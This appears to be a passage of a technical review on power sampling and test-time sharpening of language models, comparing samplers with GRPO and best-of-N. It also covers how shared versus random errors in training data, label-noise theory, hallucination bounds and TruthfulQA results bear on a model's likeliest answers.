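where $p_{\text{prop}}(x' \mid x)$ is the probability that the rewriting step turns $x$ into $x'$. The first fraction favours the likelier text. The second corrects for the fact that the rewriting step produces some texts more often than others. Suppose $x'$ is half as likely as $x$ under the base model, and the rewriting step is four times less likely to produce $x'$ from $x$ than $x$ from $x'$. With $\alpha = 4$, the first fraction is 1/16 and the second is 4, so the sampler accepts $x'$ a quarter of the time.

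None of these steps uses the correct answer. If the sampler repeated them indefinitely, its outputs would follow the power distribution exactly, but the number of repetitions needed can grow exponentially with the length of the text. Working in blocks is meant to reduce this problem. On MATH500, where responses averaged 679 tokens, Karan and Du estimate that power sampling generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

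### Scores against reinforcement learning

Karan and Du compare power sampling with GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning. They used questions from MATH for the GRPO training. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, with one response per question.

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
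| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

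On the two Qwen models, power sampling comes within four points of GRPO on maths and beats it on programming, which the GRPO training here did not include. The Phi-3.5 results are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because GRPO barely improved that model's maths and left its HumanEval score below that of ordinary sampling. Power sampling's 59.8-point lead on HumanEval therefore mostly reflects the failed training. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct is also a post-trained model, although Karan and Du group it with the base models.

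Low temperature accounts for much of the improvement and takes almost no extra compute. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, it provides 19.4 of the 25.2 points that power sampling gains over ordinary sampling. Sharpening whole traces should therefore be judged by power sampling's gain over low temperature, which ranges from 1.5 to 14.7 points in the table.

Karan and Du also measured how likely the different responses were under the base model. On MATH500, GRPO's responses clustered at the highest per-token likelihoods, while those from power sampling were slightly less likely and more spread out. They take this as support for the view that reinforcement learning mainly sharpens what the base model can already do. Power sampling's greater variety helps when a question counts as solved if at least one of several responses is right. By that measure, it clearly beat GRPO with two or more responses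 per question. Favoring likelier responses more strongly did not always improve accuracy, which on MATH500 was highest at $\alpha = 4$ and changed little for other values above 2.

### Do the gains come from the power distribution?

In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue that the existing samplers don't reach their target distribution. When they ran Karan and Du's sampler for 400 steps, it got stuck more and more as $\alpha$ rose. The likelihood ratio dominated the acceptance probability, so the sampler accepted almost any likelier text and rejected almost everything else.

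They found a different problem in Power-SMC, a faster sampler. It generates many partial traces in parallel, gives each a weight, and periodically replaces low-weight traces with copies of high-weight ones. With 64 traces and $\alpha = 4$, the weights became so uneven within 64 tokens that the set was equivalent to only about eight independent samples. By the end, the traces had only six distinct beginnings among them.

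If both samplers mainly search for likely text, a simpler search should do about as well. To test this, Talwar and colleagues drew 16 traces at temperature 0.25 and kept the one with the highest total or average log-likelihood. In a variant with resampling, they paused generation every 64 tokens, kept the four most likely partial traces and copied them to refill the set. They also trained models to sample from the power distribution directly, using a method they call Power-RLOO. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

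| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GPQA | Phi-3.5, MATH500 | Phi-3.5, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1 | 31.4 | 75.4 | 35.1 | 41.7 | 29.4 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 31.9 | 76.9 | 35.8 | 46.6 | 28.0 |
| Best-of-16, average | 67.2 | 32.2 | 77.0 | 36.5 | 43.8 | 28.7 |
| Best-of-16, total | 62.6 | 32.2 | 75.9 | 36.5 | 43.8 | 28.6 |
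| Best-of-16 with resampling | 70.0 | 29.7 | 76.9 | 32.6 | 45.6 | 26.5 |
| Power-RLOO | collapsed | collapsed | 78.4 | 41.0 | 43.6 | 29.2 |

On MATH500, the variant with resampling achieves at least 80% of Power-SMC's gain over low-temperature sampling. Plain best-of-16 achieves only about half of Power-SMC's gain for Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3.5, even when it selects by average score. When it selects by total log-likelihood, it does slightly worse than low-temperature sampling on Qwen2.5-7B. On GPQA, Power-SMC barely improves on low-temperature sampling, and the resampling variant loses 1.7 to 2.9 points.

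Power-RLOO rests on a result from reinforcement learning. If the reward for a trace is proportional to its log-likelihood under the base model, and the trained model is penalized for moving away from the base model, then the optimal trained model samples from exactly a power distribution. The size of the reward relative to the penalty determines $\alpha$. Talwar and colleagues sample at temperature $1/\alpha$ throughout training, so the model only has to learn the effect of each token on later ones, which low temperature doesn't account for.

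For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the post-trained version of the model, this gave the best scores in the table. Phi-3.5 gained 1.9 points over low temperature on MATH500 and nothing on GPQA. Talwar and colleagues write that best-of-16 by average log-likelihood beats Power-RLOO on GPQA, but in their table Power-RLOO scores higher for both models. They conclude that aiming accurately at the power distribution helps only when the model is already fairly good at the task. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from only two models. It is also hard to tell how close Power-RLOO came to the power distribution, because the measure they track during training includes an unknown constant.

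Training the Qwen2.5-7B base model with Power-RLOO failed. Shorter traces have higher total likelihoods, and the training drove the model towards responses that were far too short. Talwar and colleagues suggest that other samplers avoid this because they never reach the power distribution. This explanation fits a result that surprised Karan and Du, whose power samples averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for ordinary samples. An accurate sampler should probably have produced shorter responses.

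Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, give the strongest evidence that these samplers do more than select. They changed the second step of Karan and Du's algorithm to pick positions where the next-token entropy has just risen, instead of choosing positions uniformly at random. In a proof by induction, for example, the choice of method comes early, so a random position is likely to fall after it and the rewrite changes only details. To check that rises in entropy mark such decisions, they rewrote MATH500 solutions 16 times from each of several positions. After the largest rises, the number of different final answers was 63% of the number of rewrites, compared with 47% after the smallest.

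They then compared their sampler with best-of-N, which chose the trace with the highest average log-likelihood and was given at least as many tokens as the sampler had used, including those in rejected rewrites. The sampler scored higher than best-of-N at ordinary temperature in all six combinations of model and benchmark, and higher than best-of-N at low temperature in five. Neither comparison included the variant with resampling. Together with Talwar and colleagues' results, this suggests that changing a trace partway through works better than choosing among finished ones, whether or not the resulting traces follow the power distribution.

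Exact sampling seems unnecessary. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also rewrites at high-entropy positions, but it skips blocks where the model is nearly certain of every token and omits part of the correction in the acceptance probability. This method was up to 12.6 times faster than the original sampler and had the best or joint best accuracy in five of nine settings.

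The original sampler's advantage over low temperature also shrank when Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu reran it on five models. The sampler beat low temperature by 2.2 to 5.1 points on MATH500 and by 2.1 to 4.0 on HumanEval, where Karan and Du had reported 6.1 to 14.7. On GPQA it did slightly worse than low temperature for four of the five models. But Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu used a higher power on HumanEval and allowed longer responses on GPQA than Karan and Du did.

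### When does sharpening help on a given question?

Whether a small increase in $\alpha$ helps depends on a covariance. Let $f$ be any feature of a trace, such as its length or whether its answer is correct. Its average under the power distribution changes with $\alpha$ as follows:

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}_\alpha[f] = \mathbb{E}_\alpha[f \log p] - \mathbb{E}_\alpha[f]\,\mathbb{E}_\alpha[\log p] = \mathrm{Cov}_\alpha(f, \log p)$$

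Zenn and Geiping state this identity for features in general. It follows from differentiating the definition of $p_\alpha$. A small increase in $\alpha$ changes the weight of each trace in proportion to its log-likelihood, which gives the first term. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives the second. Raising $\alpha$ therefore makes a feature more common if it correlates with high likelihood and rarer if it correlates with low likelihood. Longer responses tend to have lower likelihood, which is why Power-RLOO drove the base model towards short ones.

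Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, apply the identity to correctness. If $P(\alpha)$ is the probability that a sampled trace is correct, then

$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha} = P(\alpha)\,\big(1 - P(\alpha)\big)\,\delta(\alpha)$$

where $\delta(\alpha)$ is the average log-likelihood of the correct traces minus that of the wrong ones, both under the current power distribution. Suppose half of the samples are correct and the gap is 0.4. The derivative is then 0.1, so raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 1.1 adds about one percentage point. With a gap of −0.4 it takes away one percentage point.

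The identity applies to one question at a time, because the power distribution redistributes probability only among traces for the same question. A strong correlation across questions, like the one on MATH500, is therefore no reason to expect sharpening to help.

If likelihood and correctness are uncorrelated for a question, a small increase in $\alpha$ leaves accuracy unchanged. A larger increase may still change accuracy, because the gap between the average log-likelihoods of correct and wrong traces changes with $\alpha$. Xiao and colleagues show that the derivative of this gap is the variance of log-likelihood among correct traces minus the variance among wrong ones. If the two groups start with the same average but the wrong traces vary more, more of the likeliest traces are wrong, and raising $\alpha$ begins to favour wrong traces. At very large $\alpha$, the gap approaches the difference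 in log-likelihood between the likeliest correct trace and the likeliest wrong trace.

When likelihood and correctness are negatively correlated, sharpening lowers accuracy, at least at first. Zenn and Geiping found that the correlation among traces for the same question was positive for some questions and negative for others, so sharpening should help on some and hurt on others. The average correlation was positive only on MATH500, which fits the gains there and the lack of gains on GPQA, but not the gains on HumanEval. Their samples were drawn at low temperature, which had already removed many of the improbable traces. At ordinary temperature, a long trace often contains a few very unlikely tokens that lead it into error, so low likelihood is probably a more reliable sign of mistakes. That would explain why low temperature alone improves accuracy so much.

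Xiao and colleagues tested whether the best power varies by question, running Karan and Du's sampler with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 20 MATH500 questions at powers $\alpha$ = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. One question reached its highest accuracy only at 16, another was already at 100% at 2, and others did best at values in between. Compared with using the best power for each question, using a single power for all of them lowered average accuracy by at least 13 percentage points. That smallest loss was at $\alpha = 2$, and the loss at Karan and Du's setting of 4 was 17 points. These figures are somewhat too high, because the best of five noisy measurements tends to overstate the true best.

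To remedy this, they adjust $\alpha$ separately for each question. Because the correct answer is unknown when the model is in use, they rely on agreement among the sampled answers instead. They report consistent improvements over a fixed $\alpha$. However, if most of the samples share a wrong answer, this method will treat that answer as correct when it adjusts $\alpha$.

### One likely mistake against several correct traces

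Raising $\alpha$ can make a wrong answer with a single trace more probable than the correct answer, even if the correct answer had the most total probability before. Suppose a model can produce 29 traces for a question. Three correct traces have a probability of 0.15 each. One wrong trace has 0.30, and 25 other wrong traces, all with different answers, have 0.01 each.

| Power | Correct traces together | Likeliest wrong trace | Other wrong traces together |
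|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0% | 30.0% | 25.0% |
| 1.5 | 47.9% | 45.2% | 6.9% |
| 2 | 42.2% | 56.3% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 15.8% | 84.2% | under 0.01% |

At power 4, the three correct traces each have a weight of $0.15^4 \approx 0.00051$, for a total of about 0.0015, while the likeliest wrong trace has a weight of $0.30^4 = 0.0081$. The wrong trace is twice as likely as each correct one, so its weight at power 4 is $2^4 = 16$ times as large.

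Sharpening helps slightly at first. The gap $\delta$ is about 0.85 at power 1 because the 25 unlikely traces pull down the wrong group's average log-likelihood. As their share shrinks, the comparison becomes mainly between the correct traces and the most likely wrong one, and the gap turns negative. At power 1.5 the correct share is higher than at the start, but its lead over the most likely wrong answer has fallen from 15 points to less than 3. The lead disappears at a power of about 1.58, where $2^\alpha = 3$.

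A majority vote over many ordinary samples would get this question right. With samples drawn at power 4, a larger vote would only make the wrong answer more certain. Best-of-N by likelihood fails too, because the most likely trace is wrong and is returned whenever it is in the batch. With eight ordinary samples, this happens 94% of the time.

Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, use a diagram with this structure to explain why power sampling can reduce the accuracy of voting. They tested three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on olympiad maths problems (LiveAoPSBench), university physics (PHYSICS) and programming (BigCodeBench). Each model wrote eight responses per question at temperature 1. They then compared a vote that counts every response equally with one whose weights correspond to power 4.

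The weighted vote scored lower in seven of the nine settings, including all six on maths and physics, where it lost 1.8 to 18.5 points. Programs have no short answer to count, so on BigCodeBench the researchers instead chose the response most similar to the others. There the weights helped two models and hurt the third.

The largest loss was for Nemotron-4B on the maths problems, where weighting votes by likelihood cut accuracy from 34.1% to 15.7%. A single response from the model scored 21.5%, so the weighted vote was worse than not voting at all. For the other two models, the weighted vote beat a single response on both maths and physics, but not the equal vote. Likelihood helped somewhat in choosing among these models' responses, but agreement between responses helped more.

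Yang and colleagues reweighted existing responses instead of drawing new traces from the power distribution. They multiplied each response's vote by $p^{\alpha-1}$, since ordinary sampling already supplies one factor of $p$. At power 4, a difference of 2 in log-likelihood makes one vote count about 400 times as much as another. Differences of this size are surely common among traces that can run to 16,384 tokens, so a single trace probably determines the outcome of many of these votes, which would make the test closer to best-of-8 by total likelihood. Length bias may also account for part of the losses, since they used total log-likelihood. On another dataset, they compared weighted votes with repeated power sampling, and the two gave the same answer to 99.55% of the questions. But those weighted votes used the output of Power-SMC, not ordinary samples, so the result doesn't show that the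 two procedures agree here.

In one setting, the typical probability of a correct trace rose from 0.433 to 0.464 with power 4, but the typical margin between the correct answer and its strongest competitor fell from 0.132 to −0.072. As at power 1.5 in the example, the correct answer gained probability, but the leading wrong answer gained more. An evaluation that draws only one response per question would show an improvement.

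Yang and colleagues also point out that the same power can have very different effects on different questions. If two traces differ by 0.1 in log-likelihood, raising the power from 1 to 4 multiplies the ratio of their weights by 1.35, so the change hardly matters. If they differ by 5, the ratio grows by a factor of more than 3 million, which puts nearly all the weight on one trace.

To avoid this, they replace each response's likelihood with its rank among the eight and let the weight level off near the top, so that no response can count more than about 2.7 times as much as another. This removes nearly all the large losses. Compared with the equal vote, the method raised the score in five settings, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in three. The largest gain was 1.5 points and the largest loss 1.0. With the weights limited this way, likelihood can decide close votes but can rarely overturn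 a clear majority, so the method helps little when most responses make the same mistake.

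## How do errors in the training data make wrong reasoning likely?

When most of a model's samples share a mistake, one likely cause is its training data. The training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in that data, including the errors. Suppose 60% of the texts that answer a question give the same wrong answer and 40% give the right one. A model that gives the wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time has an average loss of 0.67. A model that gives the right answer 90% of the time has a loss of 1.42, so training would push it towards giving the wrong answer more often. Likelihood therefore estimates how often people write something in a given context, whether or not it is true.

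### When is the likeliest trace correct?

Suppose that a share $1-h$ of the traces people write for a question are correct and a share $h$ are wrong. Let $c$ be the share of the correct traces that are identical to the most common correct one, and $w$ the same for the wrong traces. A model that matches the data gives these two traces the probabilities $(1-h)c$ and $hw$, so its likeliest trace is correct when

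$$(1-h)\,c > h\,w \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad h < \frac{c}{c+w}$$

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, work out two cases of this condition. In the first, a short sentence has 20 equally common good translations, and the errors are 10 equally common bad outputs. Here $c$ is 1/20 and $w$ is 1/10, so the most likely output is good as long as errors make up less than a third of the data. In the second, a scientific paper has $2^{100}$ equally good possible abstracts, so errors must make up less than $7.9 \times 10^{-30}$ of the data. One bad example in a trillion would then make the most likely output bad, although sampling from the model would produce a bad output only once in a trillion draws.

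Long reasoning traces resemble the abstracts more than the short sentence, because people can word a valid derivation in an enormous number of ways, while an empty or truncated response has very few forms. Yoshida and colleagues used an exact search to find the most likely outputs of LLaMA-7B, a base model, and found that they were empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. Most of the remaining prompts asked for a fact with a single answer. In a translation model, the most likely translation was empty more often for longer sentences, even though the empty output became less probable. The probability of each good translation presumably fell faster, because longer sentences had more good translations.

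The variety of wordings doesn't matter for final answers, because all correct traces count towards the same answer. This sets $c$ to 1, and the limit becomes $1/(1+w)$, where $w$ is now the share of wrong traces that end in the most common wrong answer. If all wrong traces end in the same answer, the correct answer is the most likely only when errors make up less than half of the data. If wrong traces are spread evenly over 30 answers, the correct answer remains the most likely until errors reach about 97%. A majority vote over a very large number of samples has the same limits.

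### The same error rate with opposite results

In this example, a question has only one correct derivation, which 40% of the texts give, and the other 60% contain errors. The table shows how the probability of the correct derivation changes when power sampling squares the trace probabilities or raises them to the fourth power.

| Errors in the data | Original | Squared | Fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|
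| 30 different mistakes, 2% each | 40% | 93% | 99.98% |
| One mistake at 36%, 12 others at 2% each | 40% | 54% | 60% |
| One mistake at 60% | 40% | 31% | 16% |

In the first row, the correct derivation has a weight of $0.4^2 = 0.16$ after squaring, and the 30 mistakes together have $30 \times 0.02^2 = 0.012$. The correct share is 0.16/0.172, or 93%. In the last row, the single mistake has a weight of $0.6^2 = 0.36$, and the correct share is 0.16/0.52, or 31%. These rows are the extremes of random and shared error. A mistake that accounts for two-thirds of the errors is as common as the correct derivation, and above that share it becomes the more likely of the two.

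Reasoning usually contains both kinds of error. Yoshida and colleagues give an example of purely random error, in which every word of a 100-word story has a one in ten chance of a spelling mistake. The likeliest story has no mistakes, but a sampled story has about ten, and only about 1 in 38,000 has none. (The paper gives this last probability as $10^{-100}$, which is the chance of a mistake in every word.)

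Suppose writers get each step of a ten-step derivation right 90% of the time, and their mistakes vary. About 65% of the traces contain an error, but the fully correct trace is still the most common one, at 35%. If 60% of the writers make the same mistake at one of the steps, the correct trace drops to 15%, while the trace with only that mistake accounts for 23%. Sharpening removes the varied mistakes in the other nine steps but makes the shared mistake more probable, so the result is a derivation whose only error is the shared one.

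A model can surpass the people it learned from if their errors differ. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) considers several experts of varying skill who answer the same range of questions. A perfectly trained model learns the average of their answer distributions. If it samples from this average, its expected score cannot exceed that of the best expert. But at low temperature it approximates a majority vote among the experts, which can score higher than any of them.

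Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess models trained on the games of players below a certain rating. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than those players. The moves in its training games were less varied, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in this way. This explanation is plausible but, with only three datasets, far from proven. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states the general condition that the experts' errors must be uncorrelated.

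### What the theory of label noise adds

Researchers who train image classifiers have long studied a similar problem called label noise, in which some training images have the wrong category label. In the simplest case, uniform noise, every wrong label is equally common. With $C$ categories, the right label is then still the most common as long as the share of wrong labels is below $(C-1)/C$, a limit that *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) restates. For ten categories, the limit is 90%. A maths question has far more than ten possible answers, so the correct one could remain the most common with an even higher share of random errors.

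Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) came close to this limit in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and added 100 randomly labelled images for each correctly labelled one. About 11 of every 101 labels were then right, compared with 10.1 if all the labels had been random, but the best network still reached more than 90% accuracy. In another test, they made one wrong label more and more common, and accuracy hardly changed until that label was nearly as common as the right one.

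Random errors still increase the amount of data a network needs, because they shrink the correct label's lead over the wrong ones and make it harder to detect. Rolnick and colleagues needed 2,000 clean examples to reach 90% accuracy when there were 10 noisy labels for each clean one, and 10,000 when there were 50.

*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of the condition. When every input has one definite right label, the best classifier for the noisy data is also the best for the true labels if and only if the right label is the most common one for every input. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) reached a related result for two categories, which essentially requires most labels to be correct.

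Zhu and colleagues also show that if the condition fails on a share $\epsilon$ of the inputs, meaning that a wrong label is the most likely one there, then in the worst case any method that uses only the noisy labels loses at least $\epsilon(K-1)/K$ in accuracy, where $K$ is the number of categories. More data of the same kind doesn't reduce this loss.

The overall error rate therefore matters less than how often one wrong answer is more common than the right one. In one set of images labelled by human annotators, about 40% of the labels were wrong, but Zhu and colleagues estimate that a wrong label was the most common one for at most 4% of the images. Similarly, we cannot tell from a text corpus's overall accuracy which questions have a misconception as their most common answer.

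This theory is more favourable to classifiers than to language models. A classifier returns the label to which it assigns the highest probability, so random errors disappear from its output. But a language model that samples from an accurate copy of the data's distribution reproduces each error as often as it appears in the data.

### Errors without errors in the data

Models would make mistakes even if all their training text were true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a lower bound on how often. They relate generation to a yes-or-no task called Is-It-Valid. Half of its test cases are valid texts drawn from the training distribution, and half are drawn at random from a set $E$ of plausible errors. The model's likelihood serves as the classifier, and a text counts as valid if its probability is above $1/|E|$. The bound is

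$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where err is the probability that the model generates an error, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the classifier's error rate, and $V$ is the set of valid texts. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's own outputs that exceed the threshold and the share of training texts that do.

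The proof considers the two ways the classifier can fail. If it accepts an error, the model generates that error with a probability above $1/|E|$, so accepting many errors means generating many. The classifier may also reject valid training texts because their probability is too low. A calibrated model assigns about as much probability to texts below the threshold as the training data does. Valid texts can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that probability, so the rest must fall on errors.

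Standard training tends to make $\delta$ small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would reduce the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues expect base models to be calibrated for much the same reason. If there are many more possible errors than valid texts, a calibrated model whose likelihood separates valid texts poorly from random errors must generate errors. We can infer little from the bound about choosing among traces for one question, because the errors in the test are drawn at random from $E$ and are not the mistakes the model is most likely to make.

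The result applies most clearly to arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which a model cannot infer from anything else. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to state false birthdays at least 20% of the time. The exact theorem subtracts several correction terms, including $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ training examples. That term is still about 0.12 for a million examples, so the guarantee is informative only for large datasets.

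Kalai and Vempala's earlier version, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not include prompts or the option of answering "I don't know". With that option, a model can avoid errors by abstaining whenever it lacks the fact, but its output would then no longer match the distribution of its training text.

Both papers assume error-free training data. Kalai and colleagues mention "garbage in, garbage out" as a further cause of errors, but they consider it self-evident and don't analyze it formally, noting only that noisy data may push error rates above their bound. The condition $(1-h)c > hw$ fills this gap by specifying when an error in the data becomes the model's most likely output.

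Missing facts often produce random errors. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates. A misconception copied from the training data would be more likely to produce the same wrong answer each time. But consistent errors can have other causes. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, the same model answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to a weakness of the model, because the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counts letters reliably.

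### How wording changes the likely answer

So far, $h$ has been a fixed number for each question, but it also depends on who is writing. A medical journal and a conspiracy website answer questions about vaccines differently, and a model that predicts both well has to work out from the prompt which kind of text it is continuing. If $k$ stands for a kind of author, then

$$p(a \mid q) = \sum_k p(k \mid q)\; p(a \mid q, k)$$

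The model's answer probabilities are an average over the kinds of author, weighted by how strongly the prompt suggests each kind. Suppose careful authors give the right answer 95% of the time and careless ones 10%, and all errors repeat the same misconception. If the wording of a question suggests a careful author with probability 0.8, the right answer has a probability of 78%. If that probability is 0.3 instead, the right answer's probability falls to about 36%, even though the model has learned the same facts. Squaring the answer probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 widens the difference, to 93% and 23%.

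In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) argue that models group truthful authors together because their texts share features, such as a formal style. They call such a group a persona. To test this, they gave Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, questions from TruthfulQA, which often elicit common misconceptions. A simple classifier given only Alpaca's internal activations for the question predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of about 65%, which was above chance but far from reliable.

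They also fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on other questions about unrelated facts. An automated judge rated 39% of its answers truthful before this training and 74% after. Fine-tuning on false answers instead reduced the share to 10%. Since the facts didn't overlap, the training must have changed something more general than individual beliefs.

A change of persona could explain the gain, but some of it may come from the model simply learning to answer "no" more often. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer. On a different set of misconceptions, fine-tuning on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 31%, which is harder to explain by chance.

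A model can also pick up signs of a reliable author from earlier statements in the text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) studied a very small model trained on data in which true statements tend to occur with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The model first memorised individual facts, and later learned to separate true statements from false ones because this helped it predict what came next. If the same happens in reasoning, an early error could make later errors more likely, even ones that don't follow from it, because the text now resembles the work of an unreliable author.

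### Does truth compress better than falsehood?

Some researchers have suggested that training favours truth because correct answers are easier to compress than random errors. A model that gives a text the probability $\hat p(x)$ can encode it in about $-\log_2 \hat p(x)$ bits, so minimising the training loss amounts to compressing the data. Correct answers to arithmetic problems all follow from a few rules, but random errors have to be recorded one by one. Recording which of 30 equally common mistakes appears in each of a thousand problems takes about 4,900 bits. A learner that favours short descriptions might therefore give correct answers a higher probability than their share of the data.

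The argument doesn't extend to errors that follow a consistent rule. A learner has to store a false rule only once, just like a true one, so compression gives no reason to prefer the true rule if both are about equally simple.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested both predictions by training small models from scratch. The main dataset had 5,000 maths problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random, and in the other they followed one false rule for each type of problem, such as $a(b+c) = ab + c$.

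Earlier studies usually checked whether a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than a single wrong one. A model can pass this test even if it has no bias toward correct solutions. For example, if the correct derivation makes up 40% of the data and 30 different mistakes make up 2% each, a model that copies the data makes the correct derivation 20 times as likely as any single mistake. Krestnikov instead compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the wrong solutions that the error generator could produce. A model that copies the data scores 50% on this measure.

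With random errors, the largest model in this test, with 86 million parameters, scored 59.0%. The usual comparison with a single error gave 87.4%. Smaller models scored below 50%, but that doesn't show a preference for errors, because the measure is biased downwards for smaller models. The smallest scored only 64% even when trained on similar problems without errors. On a second dataset, the 86-million-parameter model scored 59.4%, and two smaller models also showed a preference for correct reasoning.

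With the consistent false rules, no model favored correct solutions. Scores ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, they ranged from 46.7% to 49.3%, about half as far below 50%. The result was similar on Wikipedia text in which he consistently replaced names, so that every "France" became "Japan". The exception was a false rule that added the same constant to the first product in a derivation and left the later steps correct. With that rule, the 86-million-parameter model scored 55.6%, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this.

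He also withdraws his earlier claim that the preference for truth grows with the length of the false rule's description. The score did not rise when he lengthened the description by replacing one constant with a table of 4, 16 or 64. The preference seems to depend on whether the model can predict the error from the problem. In models with 418 million to about 3 billion parameters, the correct solution scored about 55% to 57% when the errors were random, but between 43% and 45% when one digit of the problem determined which error appeared. The correct solution was still about twice as likely as the particular error in the data, so these models may have been less sure of the correct solution without favouring the false one.

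These are small models trained on artificial data, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones. At most, compression seems to give the truth a modest advantage over random errors. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct one received 36% of the probability but made up 20% of the data. Compression did not protect against a consistent false rule that was more common than the truth. The models preferred the false rule in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions followed it, and in 90% when 80% did.

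## What do experiments with misconceptions and corrupted reasoning show?

If training makes widely repeated mistakes likely, models should fail on questions with popular wrong answers, and models that have learned their training text better should fail more often. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests this with 817 short questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. It calls a false answer an imitative falsehood if the answer has a high likelihood under the distribution of the model's training text. Other false answers occur because the model has learned too little. For example, GPT-3 answered that 1241 times 123 is 14,812, when it is 152,643. A larger model should make fewer mistakes of that kind but repeat common superstitions more often.

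### Misconceptions in TruthfulQA

The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues wrote them in two batches. They tested the first batch on the largest version of GPT-3 and dropped every question it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They used that experience to write another 380, which they did not test on the model.

The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions. A person with internet access was truthful on 94% of a sample of them. The model's 58% includes uninformative answers such as "No comment", which count as truthful. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

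Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones in the same family. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. The smallest GPT-3 model's answer to what happens if you smash a mirror was only that you smash a mirror, while the largest model's answer was that you will have seven years of bad luck.

This trend has other possible explanations. Lin and colleagues selected many of the questions because the largest GPT-3 got them wrong, which biases the test against that model. But GPT-2 and GPT-Neo/J, which weren't used to select questions, showed the same trend. Larger models did better than smaller ones on questions of the same form that involved no misconception, which is evidence against the idea that the form confused them. Small models might also seem truthful because they say so little.

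A multiple-choice version of the test removes that last advantage. Lin and colleagues computed the likelihood of each true and false reference answer to a question, then scored the model by the true answers' share of the total likelihood. Larger models did worse here as well, and most models scored below chance. TruthfulQA therefore measured the likelihood of wrong text, but only for short answers, not reasoning traces.

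### Later scores and criticisms

The trend with size has since reversed. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) revised the test and reports that by then the most capable models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often scored highest. This doesn't refute the original explanation, because models like Claude have had a great deal of training beyond predicting text, and the questions had been public for more than three years. A fair test of imitation today would compare base models of different sizes on misconceptions that have not appeared in a benchmark.

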